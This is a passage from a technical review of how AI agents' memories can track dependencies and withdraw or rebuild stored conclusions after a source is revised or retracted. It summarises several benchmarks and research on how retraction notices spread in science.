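| Failed premise of a pending action | None | Block or replan the action |

A STRICT label means that the model found no other support when it chose the label. Other support can still exist, as in the second row, because it arrived later or because the model couldn't see it at the time.

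StateGraph flags a state at the end of a WEAK edge but doesn't trace what depends on it. This could end the trace too early at C1. The counterfactual question removes one source at a time, so neither T nor V looks necessary. Unless the model accounts for the fact that V includes T, it will label both edges to C1 as WEAK. In September, C1 would then become uncertain, which is reasonable, but the trace wouldn't reach the email or the order. If the model does account for the overlap, the edge from T is STRICT and the trace reaches both.

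### Results on StateChangeBench

To test the system, Wang and colleagues wrote StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases, each with a history and one new observation. The change affects nothing further in 10 cases, reaches one step in 15, two steps in 15 and three or more in 10. Seventeen cases include traps, such as a dependent state that has other support. On the cases that two people labelled, they agreed only moderately about the type of dependency the model should find (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

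The main score, Impact-F1, combines the share of a system's downstream withdrawals that were right with the share of necessary ones it made. All systems ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. CUPMem, the prototype built for STALE, is a reimplementation. All figures except token counts are percentages.

| System | F1, one step | F1, two steps | F1, three or more | Over-invalidation | Under-invalidation | Tokens per case |
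|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 12,500 |
| CUPMem with StateGraph's cascade | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 7.9 | 18.4 | 104,000 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6 | 29.6 | 90,600 |
| Full history in context | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 12.1 | 33.8 | 6,000 |
| A-MEM | 68.9 | 51.6 | 35.7 | 14.9 | 39.2 | 2,600 |
| Zep | 67.4 | 50.3 | 34.6 | 15.6 | 40.8 | 40,600 |
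| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 17.2 | 44.1 | 34,400 |

Every system did worse on longer chains, but StateGraph's score fell least. Without the cascade, its score on chains of three or more steps dropped to 17.9.

The other ablations mainly affected over-invalidation. It rose from 5.2 to 19.0 percent when StateGraph skipped the counterfactual question and treated every candidate as an edge, and to 21.0 percent when it skipped the search for independent support. When StateGraph marked every state it reached as stale, over-invalidation rose to 25.0 percent, while under-invalidation fell only from 10.8 to 9.5 percent, so this rule caught very little that the full method had missed.

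StateGraph withdrew the equivalent of about 67 of the 75 downstream states that it should have withdrawn, even though the first step proposed only 62.5 percent of the true edges. Wang and colleagues point out that missing an edge doesn't lower Impact-F1 if the edge leads to a state that should stay current. This may explain the result, but only if most of the missed edges were harmless in this way. Otherwise, StateGraph must have reached the right states through links that the annotators had not labelled. The missing edges could matter more in a messier history.

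The evidence is preliminary in other ways. The cases are short, in English, and written for this benchmark, and the paper reports no significance tests. The researchers lack records of how many times they ran each configuration and how many cases two people labelled. For the same reason, they left out their results on whether the agent took the right action. The same model proposes the edges, checks them and judges alternative support, so a single misunderstanding can pass all three stages. The paper describes independent verification as an open problem.

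### Alternatives the agent never read

Even a perfect record of what the agent used can omit information needed for a later repair. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) had agents plan purchases, schedules and resource allocations in 120 simulated workflows. A model extracted a dependency graph from the records that each agent had read, and four updates followed. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

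With GPT-6.1 Sol, recomputing everything produced a correct plan 100 percent of the time, while repairing only what the extracted graph flagged did so 73.3 percent of the time. With the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 99.4 and 87.6 percent. Sol's graph probably did worse because Sol had read fewer of the relevant records. An agent that finds supplier A suitable doesn't need to read about suppliers B and C, but if A later drops out, the graph doesn't lead to B or C.

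Retinraj then gave the extracting model a directory of all the records, showing their identifiers and field names but not the unread values. On 60 new workflows, Sol's graph matched full recomputation at 100 percent but saved only an estimated 4 percent of total cost. Luna reached 84.8 percent. For plans this small, recomputing everything may be better.

### PACMI and questions about the past

PACMI, by Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on StateGraph, gives each record one of four validity states. After the supplier's price rise, they would apply as follows:

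| State | Meaning | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Can support current answers | September price list |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that changed, and may still be right | C2, "200 packs cost 2,400 dollars" |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | The March order |
| Superseded | A newer value has replaced it | March price list |

The type of edge determines a linked record's new state. A record that a superseded record "supports" needs verification, and a decision that "used" the superseded record becomes historical only. PACMI then adjusts its search scores to suit the question. For a question about the present, an active record gains 0.12 and a superseded one loses 0.22. For a question about the past, the superseded record gains 0.12 and the active one only 0.04. "What does a pack cost?" should therefore bring up 13 dollars, and "What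 did we pay in March?" should bring up 12.

Overwriting makes the second question hard to answer. In PACMI's benchmark, a system that rewrote outdated memories in place correctly answered only 42 percent of questions about the past, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. In one case, the rewriting system had changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist. When asked about the user's earlier profession, it answered that it was unspecified.

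Retracted sources should stay available too, because an auditor who asks why the company bought 200 packs needs to see C1 and T. Retracted sources need a different label from the old price, though, because the price was right in March and T was not. PACMI's code has a separate state for records that new evidence contradicts, but the benchmark never uses it.

The benchmark has 100 cases and 300 questions. PACMI made 3 errors, while the best of the other systems, modelled on A-MEM, made 29. The difference is statistically significant. However, human annotators supplied PACMI's dependency edges, so the result shows what a system can do once it has them. Every case uses the same two-step chain among six memories, and everything downstream is supposed to change, so the test can't show whether PACMI withdraws dependent records that should stay.

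Removing the cascade raised the number of errors from 3 to 11, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). With so few memories, the search returned the new evidence for 98.7 percent of questions, so the answering model could usually infer the consequences without the cascade. Removing the check on the question's premise had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact from 3 to 50.

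### Checking a claim before the agent repeats it

StateGraph and PACMI trace forward from a change. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also checks backward from what an agent is about to say. A model called the Interpreter translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing, supporting, undermining and revising. An ordinary program then applies these operations to a map of claims, which records each claim's status and links it to its support.

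Before the agent makes a claim, the program follows these links back and accepts the claim only if nothing it reaches has been withdrawn. The program would reject an October reply that repeated C1, as long as the map contained the retraction and a path from C1 to T. It can also follow the links in the other direction to list everything that depends on a withdrawn record.

That search has to cover more than one step. In 64 scenarios from investigation files, with the dependencies supplied, a one-step search found the exact set of affected items in only 13, while the full search found it in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain, and got 61 right when it saw the outline of the whole file, about 51,000 tokens. Once the dependencies are known, tracing is easy for either a program or a model, but the program is faster, taking under a microsecond.

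The gains are smaller when a model has to build the map from ordinary conversation. GPT-4o did this for BEAM's long conversations. When part of the evidence had later been revised, answers scored 0.249 with the verifier and 0.202 with ordinary retrieval. Without revisions, they scored 0.347 with the verifier and 0.353 with retrieval. The verifier did far better on lists of numbered facts where a higher-numbered fact replaces a lower-numbered one. On questions that combined several facts, accuracy rose from 4–13 percent with retrieval to 64–74 percent with the verifier, but the program received those updates in structured form.

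How well the Interpreter works depends on the model. In a written 13-turn conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the right operations in 63 percent of turns with the most helpful prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 29 percent. Newer models would probably do better.

Like Tether, the check treats everything a claim rests on as necessary, so recording a second, independent trial in support of C1 would only make C1 easier to invalidate. A better model would not fix this flaw, but StateGraph's search for independent support avoids it.

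### Withdrawing too much or too little

An answer affected by under-invalidation looks normal to the user. In October, a fourth manager asks about falls and reads that the supplement reduces them. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent returns to a team with an itinerary that still names a hotel the others have replaced, and the traveller may not find out until check-in.

An assistant that over-invalidates seems forgetful or fussy. It asks a manager to confirm a price she confirmed last week, drops a good plan, or writes to withdraw a true statement. After several unnecessary warnings, the manager may ignore the one about T.

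Overall accuracy can hide this second kind of error. On one benchmark that Xiong and colleagues used, agents that returned with an empty memory scored 96 to 98 percent overall, even though they had kept none of their valid information. The researchers' system, TRACE, kept 93 to 98 percent of the valid information and rejected 98 to 99 percent of the invalid information.

There is good reason to search broadly for affected items, because a later check can remove an item that was wrongly included but can't recover one that was missed. When Retinraj removed about 30 percent of the edges, none of the repaired plans was fully correct. Adding false edges left accuracy about the same but increased the number of decisions to review by more than 60 percent. TRACE starts with a broad scan for possible effects and then verifies each one.

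But most of the items a broad search flags may still be true. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) reports that after changes to written rules, following recorded dependencies flagged 56 items, of which 40 needed replacing. Flagging everything that came from the same document would have flagged 120.

In *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, Anand (2026) tested 604 claims about software libraries. Code changes had made a quarter of the claims false. A tool that tracked which code each claim depended on caught 87 percent of the false claims, but only 41.5 percent of the claims it flagged were false. In the original data, where changes falsified 1.8 percent of claims, about one in 27 flagged claims would be false.

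Asking a cheap model whether each specific claim still held was more precise. At the natural rate, about one in six of the claims it flagged would be false, but it missed 28 percent of the false claims, while the tool missed 13 percent. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When the model was asked whether the change preserved the software's behaviour, its precision in the test was 29 percent, barely above the 25 percent from flagging everything. This suggests that the assistant should ask "does C1 still hold without T?" rather than "is this retraction important?"

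Anand considers wrongly withdrawing a claim worse than keeping a stale one, because withdrawal destroys information, while a stale claim can be corrected later. That is true if the memory deletes withdrawn claims. If the assistant keeps the record, it can quickly restore C1, whereas a reorder based on a stale C1 is harder to reverse.

The right balance depends on what each error would cost. Let p be the chance that a claim no longer stands, U the harm of leaving a bad claim in use, and O the harm of withdrawing a good one. Withdrawing does less expected harm when

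p > O / (O + U)

Suppose a reorder based on a bad C1 would waste 2,600 dollars, and pausing it would cost 50. The assistant should pause the reorder if the chance that C1 has failed is above about 2 percent. For the nut-allergy warning, O is far larger than U, so the assistant should be almost certain before withdrawing it. Sending the managers a correction also needs stronger evidence than pausing an order, because a mistaken correction is harder to undo than a mistaken pause.

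Sometimes the assistant can't tell from the evidence it has whether a claim is affected. *EA-Graph* (2026), which concerns coding agents, adds "unprovable" to the usual outcomes, "affected" and "unaffected", because a system with only those two has to guess when someone withholds the content it needs. C1 belongs in that third category until the assistant obtains the four other trials.

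## Repairing memory by recomputing, re-reading or withdrawing

Suppose the trace shows that the retraction of T affects two items in the assistant's memory, C1 and the nutrition plan that it built on C1. The assistant has four options for repairing them:

| Option | What the assistant does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw only | Takes C1 and the plan out of use | Nothing replaces them |
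| Rebuild everything | Works out every stored item again from valid sources | Repeats work on prices and rotas that the retraction didn't affect |
| Rebuild the affected part | Works out only C1 and the plan again | Misses items whose dependency edges are absent |
| Keep no derived memory | Reads the current sources each time someone asks | Pays for the reading every time |

The best choice depends mostly on how complete the dependency edges are and how reliably the model can redo its own work.

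### Withdrawn items can still turn up in searches

Withdrawal takes the least work, but it has no effect unless the memory's search step excludes withdrawn items. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this on five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. They stored an organization's old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one forbade it.

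No system withheld the old policy in every case, and the reasons differed:

- Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 never recorded the revocation when they had to infer it from ordinary text.
- Zep recorded it in six of nine scenarios, but its search results don't show a fact's status, so an application can't filter by it.
- Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, does show the status, but by default it returns revoked facts anyway.

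Mem0 did withhold the old policy when the researchers gave it an explicit expiry date, as long as they left its filter on.

With Graphiti, and with Mem0's filter off, the search ranked the old policy first in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials. Filtering out revoked records before the agent saw them reduced the rate to zero. Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 percent, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was out of date. The rate for individual models ranged from 15 to 60 percent, with no clear link to capability.

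Shen and colleagues also built a guard that sits between the agent and any memory system. It withholds records that the system has marked as revoked, then looks for pairs of facts that contradict each other and withholds the older one. An early version treated the fact listed first in the search results as the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100 percent with a system that supplied no dates. The guard now keeps both facts and reports a conflict when it can't determine which is older. Where systems had to infer the revocation from text, unsafe actions with the guard fell from 364 to 315 out of 810 on Zep but rose from 44 to 53 on Cognee.

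The guard's contradiction check, like others, would miss the problem with C1, so the assistant itself has to mark C1 as withdrawn, and its search has to take the mark into account.

### Early cutoff

Programmers use build systems to turn source files into a finished program and, after an edit, to repeat only some of the steps. In *Build Systems à la Carte*, Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) call a build system minimal if it runs each step at most once per build, and only when the step depends, directly or indirectly, on an input that has changed.

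In their example, a program is linked from two compiled files, main.o and util.o. If a programmer edits the source file main.c, the build system has to rebuild main.o and relink the program, but it can leave util.o alone. If the edit only added a comment, the new main.o is identical to the old one, so the program doesn't need relinking. Stopping at this point is called *early cutoff*. The build systems Shake and Bazel do this, but Make doesn't because it checks modification times, and a recompiled file is newer even if its contents are the same.

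Early cutoff could save the assistant a lot of work. Suppose it obtains the four trials in W, pools them without T, and again concludes that the supplement reduces falls. The nutrition plan used only that conclusion, so the assistant can reinstate the plan unchanged. If the trials instead show a benefit only for residents over 80, the conclusion has changed and the plan needs reworking.

This is harder with a language model than with a compiler. Mokhov and colleagues treat the compiler in their example as a pure function, which always gives the same output for the same input. A model may word the same conclusion differently each time, and any rewording would change the hash. The assistant could store the parts that matter, such as the effect, the group of residents and the dose, as separate fields and compare those. It could also ask a model whether two sentences mean the same thing, but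 the model may be wrong.

Results can also be identical when the evidence has changed. C1 may have the same wording in September as in March but rest on four trials instead of five. The plan can stay as it is, but the record of C1's support has to change, and the managers may need to know that the evidence is weaker. If the plan depends on the strength of the evidence, the assistant should compare that too.

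Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, tested this distinction in 24 artificial scenarios, each a four-stage workflow in which a decision needed both a number and a current approval. Rebuilding everything took 96 stage runs and was always right. A method that compared contents and also checked that each result's evidence and approval were current was always right too, and took 45 runs. Make took 47 and failed in six scenarios. In four of those, every value was correct but at least one no longer had valid evidence or approval. The researchers chose some scenarios to exploit Make's reliance on timestamps, so its failure rate here is a poor guide to ordinary use.

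### MemoRepair: withdraw first, then rebuild

An assistant that repairs items one at a time may use a bad item while rebuilding another. The MemoRepair method of Zhao and colleagues prevents this by withdrawing the whole cascade before it rebuilds anything:

1. **Withdraw.** The system takes the failed source and everything derived from it out of use.
2. **Rebuild.** It reruns calculations that it can repeat exactly, and has a model rewrite summaries and procedures where enough valid support remains. Items it can't rebuild stay withdrawn.
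3. **Validate.** It tests each new version, for example by running a rebuilt procedure in an isolated environment.
4. **Republish.** A new version goes into service only if it passes and every rebuilt item that it needs has passed too.

Skipping the first step roughly halved the repair time, but the old items stayed in use throughout the repair. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar precaution for replaying an agent's earlier steps. The system withholds invalidated claims until it has replacements, so later steps can't cite them.

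Some items aren't worth rebuilding. MemoRepair gives each item i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and chooses the set of items with the largest total of

wᵢ − λcᵢ

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. If an item needs another rebuilt item, the set must include both. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.3:

| Item | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary s | – | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
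| Answer q | s | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Skill (a stored procedure) | – | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |

The system repairs both the summary and q because q depends on the summary and together they total 0.3, though the summary alone wouldn't be worth repairing. The skill is unrelated to either and stays withdrawn. With λ below 0.2, the system would also repair the skill, and with λ above 0.4, it would repair nothing.

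With three items, it is easy to check all eight combinations. With 40 there are more than a trillion, so MemoRepair turns the choice into a *minimum cut* problem, for which fast exact methods exist. Picture a network of pipes from a source to a drain:

- A pipe of capacity 0.7 runs from the source to q, for what the system would gain by repairing q.
- A pipe of capacity 0.4 runs from s to the drain, for what it would lose by repairing s.
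- A pipe that nobody can cut runs from q to s, because q needs s.
- A pipe of capacity 0.5 runs from the skill to the drain, but nothing flows into the skill.

Stopping the flow requires cutting either the 0.7 pipe, which means giving up q, or the 0.4 pipe, which means accepting the loss on s. The system cuts the 0.4 pipe because it is smaller, then repairs q and s, which are still connected to the source.

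In the experiments, six existing memory systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected items available after a source had failed. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design, since a system that withdrew everything and rebuilt nothing would also leave none. The more informative result is how much it recovers afterwards. On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use records, attempting every possible repair after a correction restored 48.8 percent of the candidate items, while MemoRepair restored 45.1 percent at 57 percent of the cost. Little was recoverable after deletions on MemoryArena, a benchmark of long memory histories. Attempting every repair there restored 5.5 percent, and MemoRepair restored 5.1 percent.

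The zero also depends on a complete provenance record. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1 percent of the dependency edges at random, 17.7 percent of affected items stayed in use. Removing 5 percent raised that to 61.8 percent. One missing edge near the source can hide everything further along the chain. Tether missed far more than 5 percent of the edges when users stated dependencies separately from their requests. The graphs aren't directly comparable, but MemoRepair's guarantee probably wouldn't hold in an ordinary conversation.

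Weak validation can also undo much of the benefit. Checking only that a new version had the right format would have let through 88.6 percent of bad versions, and checking only that it still did its task would have let through 29.8 percent. Skills learned by training a model need a further step, because withdrawing stored items doesn't change the model's weights. In the ToolBench experiment with such a skill, repairing the store alone suppressed 12.5 percent of the information the model was supposed to forget, compared with 86.4 percent when the system also retrained the model to forget it.

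### Which edits to allow

A repair may only partly succeed, so the assistant should keep track of what is left to fix. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin and colleagues propose re-examining everything that depends on a source that has just changed or on an item that failed its last check. Suppose the assistant corrects one budget after the price rise but leaves another at 12 dollars a pack. The price doesn't change in October, so a search that starts only from new changes would miss the second budget.

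They tested narrower editing on six invented workspaces, each with four projects and two rounds of source changes. DeepSeek Flash left 18.8 percent of items wrong when it could edit everything and then review its own work, compared with 5.6 percent when it could edit only what the dependency index flagged. Rebuilding everything is therefore risky partly because the model damages items that were correct. The narrower scope didn't reduce total token use, because building the index used more tokens than the narrower editing saved.

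GLM-5.3-Flash made no errors with full access, but it got 2.8 percent of its items wrong with the index. The index was missing 12 of 426 edges, all in one workspace, so the model could not reach two outdated items. Feedback from an automatic checker brought its error rate back to zero. Remembering failed items helped GLM finish the same repairs with fewer calls, but it made DeepSeek worse. In one workspace, DeepSeek changed the packaging instructions to match an incorrect product description.

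The care-home assistant could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its memory has the old price of 12 dollars a pack and a correct budget of 2,600 dollars for 200 packs. It notices that the two don't agree and changes the budget to 2,400 dollars. The memory is now consistent, but both figures are wrong. A check that only compares the budget with 200 times the stored price would accept the edit.

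Lin and colleagues compared several rules for accepting such edits, using 130 that DeepSeek had proposed. Accepting every edit introduced new errors in 13 cases, and checking each item against the items it directly used introduced them in five. Two stricter rules introduced none. Rejecting the whole proposal if any part failed improved the memory in 48 cases. Accepting an item only if it and everything upstream of it had passed improved the memory in 67. Under this last rule, the wrong price would block the change to the budget.

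This rule can be too cautious for a model that makes few mistakes. GLM's proposals did no new damage under any rule, and the upstream check held back some correct edits. The experiments also used exact rules to decide whether an item was right, but whether four trials support C1 is a matter of judgment, so a checker could also be wrong.

### When the model gets the new answer wrong

Noticing that an item is out of date helps only if the agent can then work out the right replacement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured the two steps separately, using the identity

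Update = (1 − m)r + ma

Update is the share of changed items that are correct in memory afterwards. The share of changes the memory misses is m, and the share of re-derived items that are correct is r. Among the changed items the memory didn't invalidate, a is the share that are still correct, for example because it derived a new value from a later record.

Suppose a memory misses a tenth of changes (m = 0.1) and a = 0.05. If it re-derives a quarter of the items correctly (r = 0.25), Update is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.23. Raising r to 0.91 increases Update to about 0.82. Catching every change while leaving r at 0.25 increases it only to 0.25.

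The benchmark generates a year of email, calendar entries and other records for each of 20 invented people. A memory derives 48 items per person from these records. Most are facts it can read directly from a record, such as the person's employer. Six are values it has to compute using the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The researchers then revise records, delete them, or change the definitions.

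Most of the difficulty came from computed values. Each of four open-weight models, ranging from 8 to 20 billion parameters, re-derived at most 25 percent of the changed computed values correctly, while exact recomputation by the researchers' own code got at least 91 percent right. On ordinary facts, all the models but Llama-3.1-8B came close to exact recomputation. After a change of definition, detecting changes raised Qwen3.5-9B's overall Update score by 26.9 percentage points with exact recomputation, but by only 0.2 points when the model worked out the new values itself.

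Most of that gain remained when the model wrote a short program for each definition and ordinary software ran the program on structured records. Detection then added 25.4 points. The programs did worse than the model on ordinary facts after deletions, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed, so the software should check that a record still exists before using the result. *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026) similarly has the agent write logical rules, and an engine reports which derived facts no longer follow when someone retracts a fact.

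Stronger models can re-derive more of the changed values themselves if they see all the evidence. Given every relevant record, Claude Sonnet 5.5 re-derived 91.8 percent of the changed definition values correctly, compared with 97.3 percent for exact recomputation. Given the usual selection of 6,000 tokens, it got 50.0 percent right. Reading every relevant record took up to 44,357 tokens per value. Qwen3.5-9B got only 7.1 percent right with every record, so it lacked the ability to re-derive most of the values.

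In the care home, the assistant should use a program for anything that is really arithmetic, such as listing the homes with more than three falls this month. Pooling W without T is partly arithmetic too, since a program can combine the results once a model has read the four trial reports and extracted them.

### Records that arrive later

MemShift's reference memory detects changes by giving each derived item a key, which records the inputs whose change should trigger re-derivation. Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of key. The broader *source key* covers whole sources, so any new calendar entry triggers re-derivation of every item derived from the calendar. The narrower *citation key* covers only the groups of records, such as message threads, that contain something the model cited.

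The source key missed at most 0.6 percent of changes, but it invalidated over 99 percent of the items that hadn't changed, so it rebuilt nearly everything at every check. The citation key missed 16.9 percent of the changed items after records were revised and 32.4 percent after definitions changed. It detected every new definition, because the key includes the definition's version, but it then missed many later changes. Most of the missed changes came from records that had become relevant since the model wrote the item, or from old records that had dropped out of a time window.

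The list of homes with many falls has the same weakness. Elm House's report of its fourth fall isn't among the records the assistant cited for the old list, so no dependency edge leads from that report to the list. C1 has the problem too, since a new trial published in June wouldn't appear in its recorded support. The assistant should therefore be able to record a search or a whole collection, such as "all fall reports for this month", as a dependency, as well as single documents. For anything with a time window, it should also set a date to recompute the result.

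### Re-reading the sources

The assistant could avoid repairs by storing only its sources and reading the current versions whenever someone asks. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared this approach with several kinds of memory on public intensive-care records. In a typical case, the hospital withdraws a pharmacy record filed under the wrong patient, and an agent must then list that patient's medication using only the remaining pharmacy documents.

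These are the average tokens for the whole process with 20 patients, including the first reading, the repair and three uses:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read the current documents | 1,827 | 2,018 |
| Store extracted facts only | 4,129 | 4,924 |
| Store facts and summaries, rebuild the affected part | 7,375 | 8,676 |
| Store facts and summaries, rebuild everything | 9,717 | 11,607 |

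Rebuilding only the affected part took 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding everything. But creating the memory and reading it back used most of the tokens, and the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the short records they came from. Reusing the memory 20 times didn't make up the difference.

If a memory takes F more tokens to build and repair, and saves d tokens each time it is used, it breaks even after F/d uses and uses fewer tokens overall after that. In one of Chu's tests, F was 8,213 and d was 12.6, so the memory would have needed about 652 uses to break even. If d is negative, the memory never breaks even.

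Longer records make memory more cost-effective. Chu lengthened them to about 10,000 tokens by adding laboratory results, vital signs and nursing notes. Storing extracted facts then became cheaper than re-reading everything after three uses with Qwen and two with Mistral. Rebuilding the affected part took seven and three uses, and rebuilding everything took 14 and five. These break-even points are probably too low. In these tests, 225 of the 520 attempts to extract facts from the added documents hit the output limit, so some of the saving came from failing to store information. Many providers also charge less for text that repeats the previous request. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, none of Qwen's memory methods would have become cheaper than re-reading within 20 uses.

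Reading only the documents that the task allowed used the fewest tokens at every record length. With the longest records, it used 5 percent of the tokens that full re-reading did. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because all the added documents were irrelevant to the medication list. The result is still a fair guide for the care home, where answering a question about the price of a pack requires the price list and not the trial reports.

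Other studies of memory costs compare memory only with a full history and leave out the cost of repairs. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) puts the break-even point at about ten turns for a history of 100,000 tokens. *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026) measured three systems, with results ranging from breaking even on the first turn to not breaking even within 400 turns.

Chu found little evidence that the methods differed in accuracy. The agent never listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts, as expected, since every method had removed either the drug's record or the facts derived from it. Contrary to prediction, memory did not make the agent more likely, among the 20 patients, to list drugs from documents it wasn't supposed to use. In an early test of changed doses, the agent gave the new dose for all 13 patients with re-reading, but for only eight or nine with the two rebuilding methods.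 In the missed cases, the new dose was in the memory shown to the model, but the model left it out of its answer. In follow-up tests with groups of eight and eleven patients, none of the four main comparisons was statistically significant.

Those groups were very small. Two of the four comparisons gave p = 0.0625, the lowest this one-sided test can give when only four patients differ. In a later exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter model, re-reading had a significant advantage in two of three comparisons. The main results come from two 7-billion-parameter models that are well behind current ones, so the token counts are likely to be a better guide than the accuracy figures.

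Re-reading also gets harder when the sources no longer fit in the context window. Each MemShift history contains about 2.2 million tokens, so an agent without stored items has to search for the relevant records and may miss some. Such an agent got 61.0 percent of changed items right after revisions, 25.3 percent after new definitions and 71.3 percent after deletions. A memory with the source key scored 68.3, 27.1 and 58.2 percent, respectively, when Qwen3.5-9B re-derived the items, and 93.1, 91.6 and 73.1 percent with exact recomputation. For a model of that size, a memory is clearly better than searching only if something other than the model does the calculations.

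The assistant can also store where to look instead of what it concluded. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an archive of four records, one of which contains the answer. An agent that reads until it finds the right record needs 2.5 reads on average, while an agent that has stored the record's address needs one, even though the address contains no information about the answer. For C1, the assistant could store the locations of the four trials and a note that the journal has retracted T, and read the trials again when a manager asks. It would still need its March records to find out who received the original claim.

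## How far retraction notices travel in science

Three managers still believe C1 after the assistant has corrected its memory. Scientific publishing offers the best evidence of what happens to such readers, because journals have retracted tens of thousands of papers and researchers have counted how often people kept using them. The results are discouraging, but an agent that knows whom it told has some advantages over a journal.

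### Corrections, concerns and retractions

Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for papers so flawed that readers can't rely on their findings, whether the cause was misconduct or an honest mistake. Retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. For smaller errors, a journal publishes a correction instead of retracting the paper. If the editor doesn't yet know how serious the problem is, the journal can publish an *expression of concern* to warn readers in the meantime.

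COPE wants a retraction published as soon as the editor is confident that the paper is seriously flawed, but it sets no deadline. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends an expression of concern if a credible problem will take some time to resolve, such as several months. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose investigations have led to many retractions, calls the advice on timing too vague and would allow a few weeks between the decision and the notice.

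NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from an American standards body, lists four ways an expression of concern can end. The journal may retract the paper, correct it, or find that the concern was mistaken or out of date. It may also fail to settle the matter, in which case the notice stays up permanently. An agent that marks a source as "under review" therefore has to keep checking it, possibly indefinitely.

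### Marking the paper

NISO asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title. The colon distinguishes the label from a title that uses the word in another sense, such as a dental paper about "Retracted Teeth". NISO also asks publishers to watermark the PDF, link the paper and the notice to each other, keep the notice free to read, and send the new status to databases in machine-readable form. If a publisher has to remove the text, for example under a court order, a "tombstone" page still lists the title and authors.

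Journals mark expressions of concern less prominently than retractions. The title stays the same and the PDF usually has no watermark, so an agent that looks only for the word "RETRACTED" will miss them. The copy of T that the assistant saved in March has no marks of either kind.

NISO also asks publishers to inform, where feasible, the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the retracted paper. Its example is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, as V does. Those people then decide what to do. As with early cutoff, some retractions require no change to later work, for example when a journal published the wrong version of a paper.

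Publishers have often failed to register retractions with Crossref, the organization that keeps identifiers and other data for scholarly papers. In 2023, they had registered about 14,000, while the Retraction Watch database had 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Crossref bought that database the same year and made it free to download or query. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page, the database is updated every working day, but its coverage of expressions of concern and corrections is less complete than its coverage of retractions. The assistant should therefore also check the journal's own page for expressions of concern.

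### Citations after a retraction

People keep citing papers after they are retracted, mostly without mentioning the retraction. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites an analysis of open-access biomedical papers that found about 13,000 citations made after the cited paper was retracted. More than 94 percent of them did not mention the retraction.

A 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and three colleagues examined whether the type of notice affects citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. They followed 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 38, attached some other notice to 41 and done nothing about 70. Citations of flagged and unflagged papers rose and fell in much the same way. The notices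 came an average of five years after publication, and citations peaked at 45 to 65 months, so many arrived when interest was about to fade anyway. All the papers share one author, and Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality, doubts that the result applies generally.

Publicity seems to help retraction notices spread. In one of the best-known retractions in medicine, *The Lancet* partially retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking vaccination to autism in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38.2 percent of the works citing the paper between 2005 and 2010 noted the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 71.7 percent noted the partial or the full retraction, but more than a quarter still mentioned neither.

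### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

A citation may be only a passing mention. A review that pools a retracted trial uses its numbers, which makes the damage measurable. In the VITALITY study, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started from 1,330 retracted randomized trials and searched for every systematic review that had pooled one. They found 847. From the published data they reproduced 3,902 pooled results exactly, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials:

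| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of pooled results |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance, gained or lost | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

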